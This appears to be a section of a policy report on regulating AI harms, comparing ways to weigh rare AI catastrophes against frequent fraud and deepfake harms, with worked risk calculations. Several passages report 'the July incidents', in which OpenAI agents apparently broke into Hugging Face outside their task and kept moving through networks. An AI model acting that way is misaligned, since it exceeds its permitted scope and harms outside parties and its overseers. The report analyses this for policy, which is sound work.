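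The programmer is in a weaker legal position. Anyone who supplies a system designed to make these images breaks the ban, even if the changes took little computing power. This closes a gap left by the one-third rule for general-purpose models. But the authorities still have to find the programmer, who may be anonymous or outside Europe. They could ask the hosting site to remove the file, though a popular file can soon reappear elsewhere, as DeepNude did.

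The AI Act may not apply to the teenager at all, because its duties for deployers do not cover purely personal, non-professional use of AI. National criminal law could still apply, and the new regulation does not rule out such prosecutions. Probably nobody else will know about the image if it stays on the teenager's computer, but if the teenager shares it, the victim or a teacher can report it and investigators may be able to trace the account.

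The ban can therefore do the most against apps and websites, which need customers and usually payment, and the least against skilled people working alone. It could still prevent a lot of harm, because many people who would use a free app for two minutes would not learn to install and modify an image model.

Safeguards inside a model are less useful against fraud. Software can recognise a naked body in an image, but Puri points out that the script for a telephone scam may sound much like ordinary telemarketing. Marking AI output could help a bank or phone company recognise a cloned voice. According to William Fry, the EU's grace period for older generative systems also ended on 2 December, so these systems must now add machine-readable marks to their output. But a criminal who runs a private copy of a model can leave the mark out.

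A check on the payment avoids this problem. If an employee has to call a supplier on a known number before sending money to a new account, a false invoice can fail whether a frontier model, a small model or a person wrote it.

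## How rare catastrophes are weighed against frequent smaller harms

Criminals send false invoices every day, but no AI model is known to have caused an epidemic or permanently escaped human control. A government with limited money and staff has to decide how much to spend on each problem. Regulators, companies and researchers compare such risks in four main ways: by expected loss, by setting a minimum severity, by marginal risk, or with an explicit model of how the harm occurs.

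### Expected loss

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers make a similar calculation when they judge a developer's precautions. Suppose fraud with small models costs a country $3 billion every year, and a disaster involving a frontier model would cost $1 trillion. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, its expected loss is:

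0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

On these invented figures, fraud is the bigger problem. But an estimate of such a small probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per year | Bigger problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion | Fraud |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Fraud |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | The disaster |

The ranking reverses at a yearly chance of 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 333. It would take a very long time to learn from experience whether the country's risk is above or below that level, because ten years without a disaster are likely either way. The chance of such a decade is about 90 per cent (0.99^10) if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and 99.9 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000.

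The size of a disaster matters as much as its probability. A disaster that cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, would outrank the fraud if its yearly probability were above about 1 in 33,000. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, takes its title from the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. People who insure their houses against fire already accept this. But without some lower limit on probability, anyone could lower the priority of a present harm by imagining a large enough disaster.

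A government also has to consider how much loss its spending would prevent. If $200 million could prevent a tenth of either loss, spending it on fraud would save $300 million. Spending it on the disaster would save an average of $100 million if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, but $1 billion if it were 1 in 100.

### Severity floors

Legislators can avoid most of this arithmetic by covering only harms above a stated size, as the state laws do with their severity floors of 50 people and $1 billion. Companies also use such floors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI set its floor at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

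A law with a damage floor of $1 billion would exclude smaller harms even when they add up to more than that. Ubiquiti, for example, lost $46 million to email fraud in 2015, and twenty-two frauds of that size would together cost just over $1 billion.

Developers still have to consider probability when a law sets a floor on the size of the harm. SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", so a developer has to decide how likely a disaster must be before the risk is material. One company might choose 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

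Floors are easier to defend as a way of dividing the work between laws. A developer's safety framework would do little to stop false invoices, which banks and the police can handle case by case. For an epidemic, prosecuting someone afterwards would come too late. But the division protects people only if laws against smaller harms exist and someone enforces them.

### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California's policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had applied the idea to open-weight models in 2024.

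The test gives different results for different harms. A new open-weight model that can undress people in photographs adds little risk, because copies of DeepNude have circulated since 2019. GLM-5.3 probably added more when Z.ai released its weights, because the public could not download Mythos Preview, the model it nearly matched at building exploits. Low marginal risk is a reason not to restrict the new image model, but the test leaves out the harm people still suffer from the images, and a ban on making them may be worthwhile.

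Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which measured it directly, could not rule out either a slight drop in successes or a doubling.

Much depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies describe the risk they will accept as the amount a new model adds to existing models or other technologies. Suppose each release raises the risk by 10 per cent over the previous one. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of:

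1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI in this way can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. They prefer a baseline without AI, and SB 53's baseline is close to that.

### Modelling how a harm comes about

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, examined AI companies' thresholds for hacking. Most companies treat a threshold as a yes-or-no line and describe it with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Several concentrate on rare, spectacular attacks, such as an AI system taking over a fully updated company network by itself. Jackson and colleagues think this could lead companies to overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks, which might help attackers more overall.

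They propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that lead to it. Take a very small invented network with two variables: whether criminals have a model that writes expert-quality phishing messages, and whether phishing losses this year exceed a level that the government considers intolerable. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that criminals have such a model. If they do, the chance of intolerable losses is 20 per cent, and if they do not, it is 5 per cent. The overall chance is:

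(0.3 × 0.20) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.095, or 9.5 per cent

Now suppose tests show that a free open-weight model can write such messages, and the government raises its 30 per cent estimate to 90 per cent:

(0.9 × 0.20) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.185, or 18.5 per cent

The network can also be used to reason from an effect to its likely causes. If losses had become intolerable before anyone ran those tests, the probability that criminals had an expert-quality model would have risen from 30 per cent to about 63 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.095).

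A useful network would have many more variables, including the attackers' skill and the victims' defences. Analysts would estimate its numbers from test results, incident records and expert opinion, then vary each one to see which ability or defence changed the result most. A regulator could use the network to compare a rule for frontier models with a rule for banks, which isn't possible with a severity floor.

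The method can work without a history of disasters, and researchers have used it for rare accidents such as ship collisions. But someone still has to estimate the probabilities. If a disaster requires three steps and experts underestimate the probability of each by half, the final figure will be eight times too low. An error that large would be enough to reverse the ranking in the fraud example. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, that experts often disagree, and that security firms may exaggerate threats to sell products. Their case study was phishing, and hacking in general is better documented than most other AI risks. A network for loss of control would have to rely much more on opinion.

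A government would have to decide how much risk to accept even if it had a perfect risk model. Jackson and colleagues call this decision "a societal, not statistical, challenge", partly because the people exposed to the risk have little control over the companies that create it.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its dangers arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations. Its 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models, where they think the dilemma is most acute, and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition covered.

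The dilemma is easier when one mistake can be corrected more easily than the other. A legislature can repeal a useless reporting duty, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are released. This favours early rules that impose little burden and can be reversed, though repeal may be harder than it looks, since Hooker warns that the first numbers in a new field tend to remain in use.

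Bengio went further when the report came out in February 2026. He said several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. Speaking as a researcher, he also argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement.

At that time, he and his colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control with no clear way for people to regain it. The Hugging Face break-in does not refute this, since OpenAI could still shut its agents down. But it is direct evidence of agents attacking a real company outside their task, which strengthens the case for acting early on internal tests. It is much less useful to governments deciding whether to restrict smaller models.

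In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues treat gathering evidence as the starting point, but they do not want governments to wait until people are harmed before acting. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous harm. They accept simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence. Their historical comparisons include tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented data about the dangers of their products. Although they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives, they conclude that governments should require disclosure, protect outside researchers and collect reports of harm.

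The July incidents support this advice. OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, and the public knows how the agents behaved largely because outside investigators read the transcripts. Scott Singer, one of the California report's two lead writers, kept the same approach in the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 study of SB 53. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also called for reporting that would produce evidence from frontier developers.

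If only frontier developers have to report, the lack of evidence about smaller models could seem like a reason not to regulate them. Reports from banks, police forces and victims would provide some of the missing evidence.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk, which means helping society withstand attacks and recover from them. They also make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, and argue that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would make matters worse. Both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser, so their dispute with supporters of restriction is partly about how to respond to evidence they share.

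Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. This is a weakness in assessing catastrophe, because a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance is far from the median. Their case for resilience is stronger because it does not depend entirely on that forecast. Payment checks, DNA screening and faster software updates are useful however quickly AI improves.

Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published before the July incidents, develops the case. It argues that keeping dangerous abilities in a few hands is "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The release of GLM-5.3's weights illustrates how soon a chokepoint can fail.

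According to a summary by Stephen Downes, the essay describes extraordinary interventions as those that restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. The export controls that stopped access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 come closer to this description than SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and which a legislature passed in the usual way.

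Resilience works better against frequent harms than against the worst ones. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, ten of every 1,000 attempted frauds succeed, and the victims' banks may be able to repay them. At the same rate, one in 100 attempted biological attacks succeeds and might start an epidemic. Resilience also requires many more people to act than a restriction on a few companies does. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difficulty, and think governments are reluctant to pursue resilience partly because intervening in AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

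*AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but says their recommendations may be right, because avoiding slowing down defenders is even more important when a technology is unusually dangerous. A legal review in Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so someone can oppose compute thresholds and still support the European ban on systems that make sexual images.

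The July incidents gave both sides new evidence. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open defensive tools. Hugging Face's difficulty supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because restrictions meant to stop attackers hampered a defender. But the attack began inside OpenAI, where better isolation might have prevented it, and Hugging Face's defences could not stop the agents still moving through OpenAI's network. The two approaches can also support each other, because restrictions give people time to build defences.

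### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Other critics object to how much attention catastrophes receive. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against harmful AI, said in 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Nature*'s editors thought talk of doomsday suited technology companies. But Meta's president of global affairs also warned that speculation could draw attention away from more immediate problems, and Meta had its own reasons to want regulators to focus elsewhere.

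In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

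The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
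| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent standard, about three of 69 tests would give false positives if no effects existed. In the third experiment, people in every headline group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

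Five headlines are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure lasting effects. More importantly, survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on runaway AI has less time for fraud. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, experts and donors, so their priorities can change even if the public's do not. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports a direct survey of officials, but their opinions do not show how they divide limited time and money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

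The limited evidence about institutions is mostly from 2023. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* examined policy, internet searches and funding after existential risk became prominent that spring. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about catastrophe. President Biden's executive order still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned catastrophic dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the distraction claim largely unsupported. Neither work can rule out a slower effect, since budgets and laws take years to change.

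In 2026, a European regulation banned systems for making sexual images and postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but left the duties for the largest models in force. That fits the critics' account, but legislators may have postponed the rules to save businesses money, and might have done so even if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. A better test would be to compare the committee hours, enforcement staff and spending devoted to each kind of harm in legislatures where catastrophe dominated the debate and in those where it did not.

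The Hugging Face break-in weakens the critics' distinction between real and imagined harms. But Grok's sexual images also appeared in 2026, seven years after DeepNude showed the danger.
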